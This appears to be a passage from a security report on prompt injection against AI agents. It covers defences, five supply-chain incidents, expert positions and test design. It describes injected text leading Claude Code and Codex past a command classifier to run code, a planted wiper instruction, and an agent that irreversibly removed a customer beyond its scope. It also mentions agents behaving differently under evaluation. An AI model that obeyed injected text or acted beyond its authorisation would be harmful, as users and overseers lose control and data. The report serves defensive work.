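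The closest is FIDES, which Microsoft has added to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 20 May 2026). FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. The labels follow the content through tool calls, and the framework checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs, according to Microsoft's documentation. Companies that build their own agents can use FIDES now, but those that buy finished agents have to wait for the vendor to add it.

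Google has borrowed from CaMeL more loosely. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Google Cloud tells companies that the critic is one of the protections for Chrome's automatic browsing. The isolation comes from CaMeL, but because a model makes the decision, the critic doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a fixed policy does.

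Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent may use for a task, extending the browser's existing separation between websites. The agent may read sites on one list, and may also click and type on sites on a second list. The first release tracked only the second list. Parker says Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them.

### Approvals that nobody reads

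When a company can't decide in advance whether to allow an action, it can ask the user. Chrome prompts the user for approval before its agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a stored password, and it is designed to pause before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

Each extra approval request makes the next one less effective. NVIDIA warns that developers who must repeatedly approve actions may start approving them without looking, and McKerchar describes the same habit. Neither gives a rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. NVIDIA still recommends asking for a new approval each time an action would break the sandbox's limits, because approval of a harmless connection would otherwise also cover a later harmful one.

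These two aims conflict unless the questions are rare. NVIDIA's answer is to sort actions into tiers:

1. The company forbids access to its most sensitive files, and no user can approve an exception.
2. The agent reads and writes freely in the project folder, except for configuration files.
3. The company allows specific outside operations that the work requires, such as reading one particular key.
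4. The sandbox blocks everything else unless the user approves that instance.

The first tier protects against mistakes by a tired user, because the user is never asked to approve the most damaging requests. McKerchar would similarly divide the remaining actions, approving safe and frequent ones automatically and requiring a person to approve rare and irreversible ones. He wants that person's approval tied cryptographically to the specific request, for example through a passkey, so that the agent can't fake or replay it.

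Tight limits can also drive users away. McKerchar has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful, though he gives no count. If employees then turn to ungoverned tools, as OpenAI warns, a company that reduces its approved agent's permissions could increase its total exposure.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to specify

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. A developer can work this out once for a payroll program that does the same thing every month, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks for next. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy written for a single task is too restrictive for any other, and that one broad enough to allow every task won't stop attacks.

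The user's request often leaves out what the agent will need. Ma and colleagues sorted their test tasks by how much the user had specified. Some requests gave the action and all its details, such as changing an address to a new one given in the request. Others gave the action but left the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a file. The most open-ended requests left even the action to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

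Adaptive attacks succeeded more often when the user's request specified less. Against GPT-4o-mini with no added defence, they succeeded in 32.3% of cases when the request was complete, 60.5% when details were missing and 79.2% when the action was missing too. In the last group, the user has told the agent to take instructions from a document, so an injected instruction looks like part of the task.

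Progent often allowed only read-only tools for such requests. This blocks most attacks, but it also prevents the agent from doing the items on the list. Ma and colleagues' results with Progent on open-ended work probably reflect this.

The request to fix the parser bug falls in the middle. The developer has named the action, but nobody knows which files are involved until the agent reads the failing test. The fix might need sample data from a second repository, or a new version of a package. If the company has allowed access only to the first repository, the agent must stop and ask. The company can avoid that interruption by allowing access to all its repositories, but then an agent following injected text can reach all of them too.

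Some of an agent's needs are much easier to predict than others. The company may not know which source files the agent will read, but it can be confident that fixing a parser doesn't require deleting a database or opening the payroll folder. It can permanently forbid those actions without understanding the task any better than the developer who requested it did at the time.

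## What do real incidents show?

Attackers have already tried to make an AI agent delete data, which a ban on deletion guards against. In July 2025 someone gave Amazon's coding assistant a hidden instruction to erase data, and Amazon distributed the altered assistant to developers. A coding mistake kept the instruction from reaching the agent.

This was a real attack, unlike Plugin4Shell and the disputed attacks on Claude Code, which were researchers' demonstrations. Investigators have described four more real attacks from the following 15 months in enough detail to compare with it. In all five, the attackers worked through software that developers already trusted.

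### A planted instruction that never ran

Amazon Q Developer runs as an extension to Microsoft's VS Code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub token with more access than it needed. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source, and version 1.84.0 automatically included the new code.

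The code ran under the user's account when the extension started, which is level 3. It was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent, but Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that a syntax error made the call fail. AWS found no changes to any customer's environment. The attack failed because of the attacker's own mistake, not because of a security control.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) relays an interview that someone claiming responsibility gave to 404 Media. By that account, the altered extension came out on 17 July. Outside researchers reported the problem, and AWS had released a clean version by 23 July, so the altered one was available for up to six days. AWS's first bulletin described only an attempted change that had not affected users, but two days later AWS confirmed that it had distributed the code.

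### Stolen files on a permitted site

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about six million installations a week. In August 2025 its developers added an automated check on proposed changes to their GitHub repository, but a flaw in the check let strangers run commands in the repository's build system. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned about the flaw on 21 August, the day it appeared. The Nx team tried to remove the check the next day, but a copy remained accessible, and an attacker exploited it on 24 August.

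The attacker stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of several Nx packages on 26 August. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the incident for Nx, explains that these versions ran a script during installation. This put the attacker at level 3 on each developer's machine. The script searched for sensitive data and tried to use any AI tools it found, including Claude and Gemini. It then uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository through the victim's GitHub login.

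In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) calls this incident the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for searching and theft. Strumpflohner doesn't say how often the AI tools cooperated. The script could have searched the files without them, so the incident is weak evidence that agents made the theft easier.

The theft itself succeeded on a large scale. According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, about 20,000 leaked files, and dozens of working cloud and npm credentials.

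Members of the public alerted Nx to the malicious packages. The packages lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, so the team could tell that they had not come from its normal release process. npm displayed provenance but did not require it, so the missing record did not stop users from installing the packages.

The packages were available for four hours according to Nx, or just over five according to Kurmi. The harm continued after their removal. The Hacker News (2025) reports that on 28 August Wiz described a second wave, in which someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. It affected more than 190 users and organisations and over 3,000 repositories. Wiz could not tell whether this was the same attacker, because the first attacker had left the tokens where others could find them.

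### Credentials that survived the clean-up

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a separate AI agent, running on Claude, to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands, so text in a report could steer the agent (level 1) into running an attacker's code on the build server.

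The agent could read the repository and edit reports but could not change code. However, it shared a store of reusable files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who planted files in the store could run code in the release job. Goel's warning about build pipelines with more authority than the agent that triggers them applies here, although this agent didn't need to trigger the pipeline.

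Khan, who had flagged the Nx flaw, reported this one to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the report on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The page that Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 17 February an outsider used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

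The altered version installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and did nothing else. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan doesn't say who noticed the altered version or exactly how the outsider obtained the token.

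Cline calls the change benign, while OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious. The dispute is partly about intent. The installation script ran with the user's rights, so the attacker reached level 3 and could have stolen files as the Nx attacker did. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but installing it would still have put an unapproved agent on a company's machines.

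A surviving credential also prolonged a much larger campaign by the group TeamPCP. It began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. PipeBreach's *TeamPCP Part II* (2026) reports that attackers first got in on 27 February. Only some credentials were then replaced, so the attackers kept their access for 18 days, and on 19 March they released a malicious version of Trivy. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) likewise traces the campaign to one stolen credential that nobody had revoked. OpenSourceMalware's head researcher knew of the compromise on the day of the release.

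Companies often run scanners like Trivy inside their build systems, where publishing credentials are within reach. eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers stole tokens this way and used them to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM lets a program call models from many providers through one interface, so it often handles the keys for all of them. The malicious versions searched for credentials to OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud services. They also installed a program that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes, according to an analysis by the security company Forcepoint (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is another example of level 3, on build servers as well as developers' machines.

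Dream's *TeamPCP How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's count of more than 1,000 affected business environments by 24 March. No single containment time applies, because every company that lost credentials had its own intrusion to contain. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) stresses that removing the malicious software did not end the attackers' access. The details of this incident are less certain than those of the other four, because outside security companies reconstructed most of them with less access to the systems involved than Nx and Cline had to their own. Trend Micro also points to gaps in the public evidence.

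### Eleven hours in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On 29 October 2026, its extension marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension to at most 5,000 users over about 11 hours. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for Cursor. An attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of past agent sessions, mostly from 2025.

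A few of those records still contained passwords and keys that had passed through an agent months earlier. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found further credentials there. One of these gave access to the cache, the store of copies from which the marketplace delivers extensions. The attacker put the altered extension in the cache and so reached other people's laptops.

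The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, again at level 3. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes what the Mac security company Phorion found in the code. It sent the attacker basic details of the machine and its user, including the names of up to 40 stored secrets, but not the secrets themselves. The attacker could use the list to decide which machines were worth returning to. The code also tried to give the attacker a way to log in remotely at any time.

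Remote login would have failed on most machines. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that one step required administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked. Phorion also found a bug that often skipped this step on Macs. The attacker's login key was still in place, so the attacker could get into a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that the code planted its key, set itself up to restart, and sent out the machine's details.

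This is the only one of the five incidents in which an outcome-based control visibly limited the harm. The operating system blocked an ordinary user's program from enabling remote login. The bug makes it harder to judge how effective the control was, since a more careful attacker might have asked the user for an administrator password.

Phorion was the first to notice suspicious activity on users' machines, according to *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). Phorion then published searches that companies could run on the records of Microsoft's EDR product, so those records contained traces of the attack. Cursor reports that its own monitoring detected the intrusion into its internal systems, but does not say who found the extension. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold told Help Net Security that behavioural monitoring should catch a coding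 extension planting login keys "in seconds", but the extension stayed in the marketplace for 11 hours.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) and Phorion both placed the malicious copies on Open VSX, the independent marketplace that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor later concluded that Open VSX never had them and that only Cursor's own cache was affected. If Cursor is right, even a thorough review of extensions at Open VSX would not have found them.

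Cursor removed the extension, and a cloud provider shut down the attacker's server at Cursor's request. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and blocked that attempt. Laptops took longer to clean because uninstalling the extension did not remove the login key or the programs that restarted the connection. Cursor advised users to disconnect affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and use a different device to replace every credential those machines could reach.

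### Which attacks become public

These incidents can't show how often attackers target agents or how often they succeed, because companies rarely publish reports about attacks they block. One of the few exceptions is the campaign Pillar Security described, in which Claude Code refused hostile instructions.

Public cases probably also overstate the share of attacks that arrive through software updates and understate the share that involve only text. All five incidents involved software that a publisher had distributed to the public, so the publisher had to warn its users. If injected text led a single company's agent to leak a customer file, the company might never notice, and if it did, it would have less reason to tell anyone.

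Victims also decide what to disclose, and early accounts can be wrong. AWS corrected its first bulletin within two days. Cursor's *Security notice* named one malicious version of the extension, and a later edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, named two.

The published numbers measure different things:

- Cursor's 5,000 is an upper limit on the users who may have received the extension.
- The 4,000 for Cline counts downloads, and automated systems may account for many of them.
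- SC Media gives more than 964,000 installations for Amazon Q, but this is the total since the extension's launch.
- CloudSEK's figure of about 434,000 for the TeamPCP campaign refers to build pipelines that were potentially exposed.

None of these is a count of compromised machines, so they can't be used to rank the incidents by severity.

The incidents may not be independent either. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Wiz considers the Cursor attack part of a wave of attacks on AI development platforms, which Wiz calls "Black October". If a few groups are repeating methods that worked, a defence that would have stopped several of these attacks may be less effective against other attackers.

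### What might have stopped each incident

The effect of each control in the table is hypothetical. Nobody can rerun the attack with it in place, and an attacker who found one route closed might have tried another. The vector-based column lists the earliest control that the published accounts clearly support. Some of these controls limit what a publisher's token or agent may do, but they count as vector-based here because they close a route to other people's machines.

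| Incident | Earliest vector-based control that could have stopped it (counterfactual) | Confidence | Outcome-based control that could have limited it (counterfactual) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A build token that could not change the extension's source | High; AWS identifies the token as the route | Agent permissions that exclude deleting cloud data or files outside the project | Low; the instructions never reached the agent |
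| Nx, August 2025 | A check on proposed changes that could not run a stranger's commands | High; Nx reconstructed this step | Approval on a second device before a login can create a public repository | Moderate; it would block these uploads, but the malware might have used another channel |
| Cline, February 2026 | No ability to run commands for the agent that read public reports | Moderate; Rizwan does not say how the outsider got the token | A block on installing unapproved programs | Moderate; the altered package did nothing else, but developers often have exemptions |
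| TeamPCP, March 2026 | Complete revocation of credentials after the first breach of Trivy | Moderate; several outside investigators agree, but their access was limited | Narrow, short-lived credentials for cloud and AI services | Low; it is unclear which stolen credentials the attackers used, or how quickly |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | A rule that Fireworks' key works only from Fireworks' network | Moderate; Cursor does not say where the attacker used the key | Connections to approved destinations only, enforced outside the user's account | High for the remote connection and the stolen details; none for the planted key |

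Confidence is generally higher for the vector-based controls, but this doesn't mean that they work better. Investigators concentrate on how an attacker got in and usually describe that route in detail in a post-mortem. They can say much less about how much harm a payment limit or a narrower credential would have prevented, particularly when the attack failed for other reasons.

Only publishers or their suppliers could have applied the vector-based controls. For a company that used the software, the main early defence would have been to delay installing new versions. The malicious versions of Nx and Cline were available for no more than about eight hours, so a one-day delay would probably have avoided both. A day would not have been enough for Amazon Q. It might not have helped with Cursor either, because the attacker replaced copies in the cache, and a version's apparent age may not have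 revealed the change. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company would need to make exceptions for urgent ones.

Restricting egress would have blocked the traffic in the Cursor case but not in the Nx case. In the Cursor case, the altered Claude Code extension contacted a server the attacker had rented, which no company would have had on its approved list. The Nx malware sent its files to GitHub through the victim's own login, so even a proxy that rejected the attacker's credentials would have let the files through. The company would have needed a control at GitHub itself, or fewer secrets on the laptop for the malware to find.

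In three of the incidents, the publisher knew of a weakness or an intrusion before the harmful release. Nx had a public warning five days earlier, Cline had known for eight days that its credentials were at risk, and Trivy's maintainers had already replaced some of their credentials. Each had started a repair without confirming that it was complete. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page. This test takes little effort and would probably have prevented the Cline release, because the outsider used the token that Cline believed it had revoked.

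Nx and Cline have also stopped storing long-lived npm tokens. Their release systems now prove their identity to npm each time they publish, which leaves no permanent token to steal or forget. But in both cases the known attack route led into the release process itself, and an attacker who can run code there may be able to make it publish a malicious release. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve every release with a second authentication factor.

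In 2026, agents also exceeded their authorised scope without an outside attacker. Controls that do not depend on the cause of a harmful action apply to those cases too.

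## What do developers, governments and critics advise?

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while working on a user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

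The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, gives companies stricter advice than OpenAI and Microsoft do. All three expect prompt injection to succeed sometimes, but they differ over what a company should rely on when it does.

### Why injection may be permanent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command where a website expects ordinary text, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

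A language model has no equivalent separation, because it reads instructions and outside text in a single stream. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions makes injection less likely but doesn't create a boundary. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He bases this on how current models work and doesn't present it as a proof.

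He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he sees no such fix for a model. A company should therefore assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, and use ordinary software to limit those actions. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

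David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads strangers' emails could then use only the tools a stranger could use. The Record, a cyber security news site, reports that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In the parser example, the agent would lose access to the private repository as soon as it read a stranger's text there, so it couldn't finish the fix.

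### What OpenAI and Microsoft would rely on

OpenAI wants the limit on harm to come from outside the agent. It says text from an untrusted source should never be enough to authorise a consequential action, and companies should require an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. OpenAI expects companies to start with a clearly defined purpose and consider giving an agent more access as they gather evidence that the limits work. Before each increase in access, they should write down how the agent could fail or be abused and what could influence its decisions.

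In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) groups its defences by whether they prevent an injection, detect it or prevent its impact. It also separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's preventive techniques, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, for example by inserting a special character between the words. This defence is probabilistic because the model may still obey the marked text. Microsoft also uses deterministic defences. After an outside researcher reported a leak through images in an assistant's replies, Microsoft blocked that channel regardless of what the injected text contained, then blocked similar leaks through certain links. Such blocks guarantee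 protection only for channels that someone has identified.

Where these defences aren't enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Its Copilot assistant can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for other developers, describes checking risky actions with the user as the "last line of defense". The guide also acknowledges that a layered defence is complicated to maintain, can slow the system down and sometimes blocks legitimate actions.

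OpenAI and Microsoft differ mainly in emphasis. Both would let an agent read untrusted text and use powerful tools if it is subject to enforced limits and approvals. Both sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies can deploy them safely.

### What governments recommend

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take a more cautious position in joint guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the NCSC are among its co-authors.

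The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a simpler system could do the work, or whether the organisation needs the task at all. It recommends prioritising risk containment and the ability to reverse actions over efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature.

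The agencies require a person's approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk" and leave each organisation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Two companies could therefore classify the same coding agent's actions differently if only one considered its own source code sensitive.

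The agencies recommend starting with this limit and increasing access in phases. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, beginning with lower-risk uses.

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes comments sent to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commenters widely agreed that agents face new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

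*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute think tank's own reading of the filings, found that the most commonly recommended combination was least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. One filer rejected relying on the model's refusal, citing adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, which matches what Nasr and colleagues found. Some of the companies that recommended these controls also sell them, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

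In what appears to be its response to the same request, Anthropic lists approval workflows, tool permissions that users can configure, and models built to pause before high-impact actions. The pause may fail during an attack, because injected text can lead the model to treat such an action as routine.

### The argument against deployment

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute think containment and approval are not enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes the experiment they published on 8 July 2026. They asked Claude Code and Codex to check an outside software library for security problems. Text planted in the library led both agents to run the researchers' program on the machine, taking the attack from level 1 to level 3.

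Both agents were in a mode that uses a classifier to approve commands it judges safe and refers the others to a person. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5. The researchers had written it for Claude Code, but it worked on Codex without changes. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on these models, but not how often it would succeed. The list doesn't include Opus 5, which resisted injection better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test.

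The AI Now Institute recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data if at least one of these conditions applies:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It has access to a security-critical environment, which AI Now takes to include its host, configuration files and remote services.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't sanitise it, or informs decisions about security or safety.

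AI Now is most concerned about national security and critical infrastructure, but this recommendation also covers ordinary companies. Read literally, it rules out the parser agent and almost every other coding agent that handles outside code.

AI Now doesn't accept human oversight as a remedy, because people working under time pressure may trust the agent too readily or tire of its approval requests, and then they can't intervene meaningfully. Like NVIDIA and McKerchar, AI Now gives no figure for how often this happens. The objection is strongest for frequent approvals in a busy development team and weaker for a finance officer who approves two unusual payments a week on a separate device.

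### The case for contained deployment

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, an AI vendor, agrees with AI Now about the cause. He told Infosecurity Magazine that a model cannot reliably distinguish text it reads from instructions it should follow, and that training won't remove this weakness. He added that more capable models sometimes detected inconsistencies in the planted material but ran the program anyway.

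He disagrees that the experiment undermines the use of AI for defence. He thinks it exposes a flaw in one design, where a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and can access a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as protection. He would separate these powers and strengthen runtime controls.

The agent could review the library inside a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials and cannot connect to the company's systems. Mahammadli's argument would allow this, but the AI Now Institute's recommendation would rule it out because the agent can still run code. AI Now's *Exploit Brief* argues that sandboxes are not impermeable, but the researchers did not try to escape from one in their test. The test is therefore strong evidence against relying on a classifier but weak evidence against isolation.

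AI Now's third condition is harder to answer because isolation doesn't prevent false reports. A hijacked agent in a perfect sandbox could still report that a malicious library was safe, and the company might then install it. The company could act on any flaw that the agent found and a person reproduced, but it couldn't treat a clean report as proof of safety.

### Where the positions conflict

The last column of the table shows how each position applies to the agent that fixes the parser bug. Only OpenAI discusses that case, so the other entries in the column are inferences.

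| Position | What it relies on if injection succeeds | Could the company use the parser agent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limits enforced outside the agent, with independent approval for consequential actions | Yes, to propose a fix but not merge it |
| Microsoft | Narrow permissions, blocked leak channels and the user's consent | Probably, if the developer approves risky actions |
| David C | Ordinary software that limits the agent's actions | Only if the company could tolerate an attacker using the agent's tools |
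| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Containment, reversible actions and human approval | Only if the company considers the task low-risk and non-sensitive |
| AI Now Institute | Keeping such agents out of use | No, because it reads strangers' text and runs code |

They also disagree about whether one model should check another. The six agencies recommend a second agent that validates new tasks against policy, and Microsoft recommends "critic agents". David C prefers safeguards that don't use a language model, and OpenAI would not rely on such a check alone to protect against a serious effect. The evidence favours David C and OpenAI. AI Now's attack got past a classifier built to do this kind of check, and NVIDIA's testers found that a second model gave little protection.

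OpenAI would expand an agent's access as evidence accumulates, and the agencies likewise recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it. But the agencies also warn that the weaknesses of current evaluations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. These views are easier to reconcile if the company tests the boundary as well as the agent. Testers may be unable to predict everything an agent will attempt, but they can check whether the code-hosting service refuses to merge its changes.

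### What evidence would decide between them

A useful test of containment would start with hostile code already running inside the sandbox. Skilled testers would try to reach other systems or send data out, including through permitted channels. The case for contained deployment would be much stronger if they rarely succeeded across many products and configurations, and AI Now's broad recommendation would look more reasonable if they often did.

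Researchers could test human approval by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones, sending them at the rate reviewers normally receive requests, and counting how many harmful ones the reviewers approve. They would need to test low and high request rates separately, because reviewers who do well with two requests a week may not do well with fifty a day.

AI Now's case could also weaken if several generations of models in a row resisted adaptive attackers almost completely. The lack of a formal boundary between instructions and data would then matter less in practice.

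Evidence alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. A power grid operator and an online shop owner could accept the same test results and make different decisions. The grid operator would also have to compare the agent with a human engineer, who can run hostile code or miss a flaw too when rushed.

### Testing the advice in practice

A company can test its own deployment without waiting for this research. OpenAI recommends placing harmful instructions inside otherwise useful material and tracing the attempt through to the affected system. For example, a company might test whether injected text can make its support agent send a customer's record to an outsider, using invented records and an address the testers control. The results below are illustrative.

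| Measure | How to record it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted effects | Count the trials in which the agent requests the transfer | 40 of 100 |
| Completed effects | Check whether the record arrived | 0 of 100 |
| Time to detection | Measure from the harmful request until a person sees the alert | Median 4 minutes, slowest 50 |
| Time to revocation | Measure from the alert until the data store refuses the agent | Median 6 minutes, slowest 15 |
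| Legitimate tasks completed | Run ordinary cases with and without the controls | 88 of 100 with them, 95 without |

The trials tested the egress control only when the agent attempted the transfer. In 60 trials the agent never requested it, so the control had nothing to block. If the agent had refused every time, the company would have learned nothing about that control. Testers should therefore also send the harmful request directly, using the agent's credentials, as if the model had already failed. Another reason to do this, given by the six agencies, is that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

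Completed effects need to be checked at the receiving end, because a hijacked agent's own report of what it did is unreliable. The slowest times matter as well as the medians, because in this example an attacker might keep access for more than an hour if the slowest detection and the slowest revocation coincided. The last row shows how many ordinary cases the controls blocked, here seven in every hundred, because a control that blocked everything would otherwise appear perfect.

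OpenAI also recommends that companies run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one for a compromised tool and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill can reveal that a revoked token still works or that nobody knows how to stop the agent.

### What 100 clean trials show

No completed effects in 100 trials does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each trial is independent and has the same chance p of a completed effect, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

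(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%

At that rate, 1,000 similar attacks would result in about 30 completed thefts. The company would need about 3,000 trials without a completed theft to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

The same calculation gives a higher limit for the egress control, about 7.2%, because it faced only 40 attempts instead of 100.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote ten injections and ran each one ten times, the results might provide little more information than ten independent trials, for which the upper limit is about 26%. Varying the wording, the task and where the injection appears provides more information than repeating one attack.

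Even after 3,000 varied trials, the company would know little about the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests showed. To measure this risk, a company can give several skilled testers the same time and information, let them adapt, and record how many succeed. If five testers worked independently and all failed, the share of similar testers who would succeed could still be as high as 45%.
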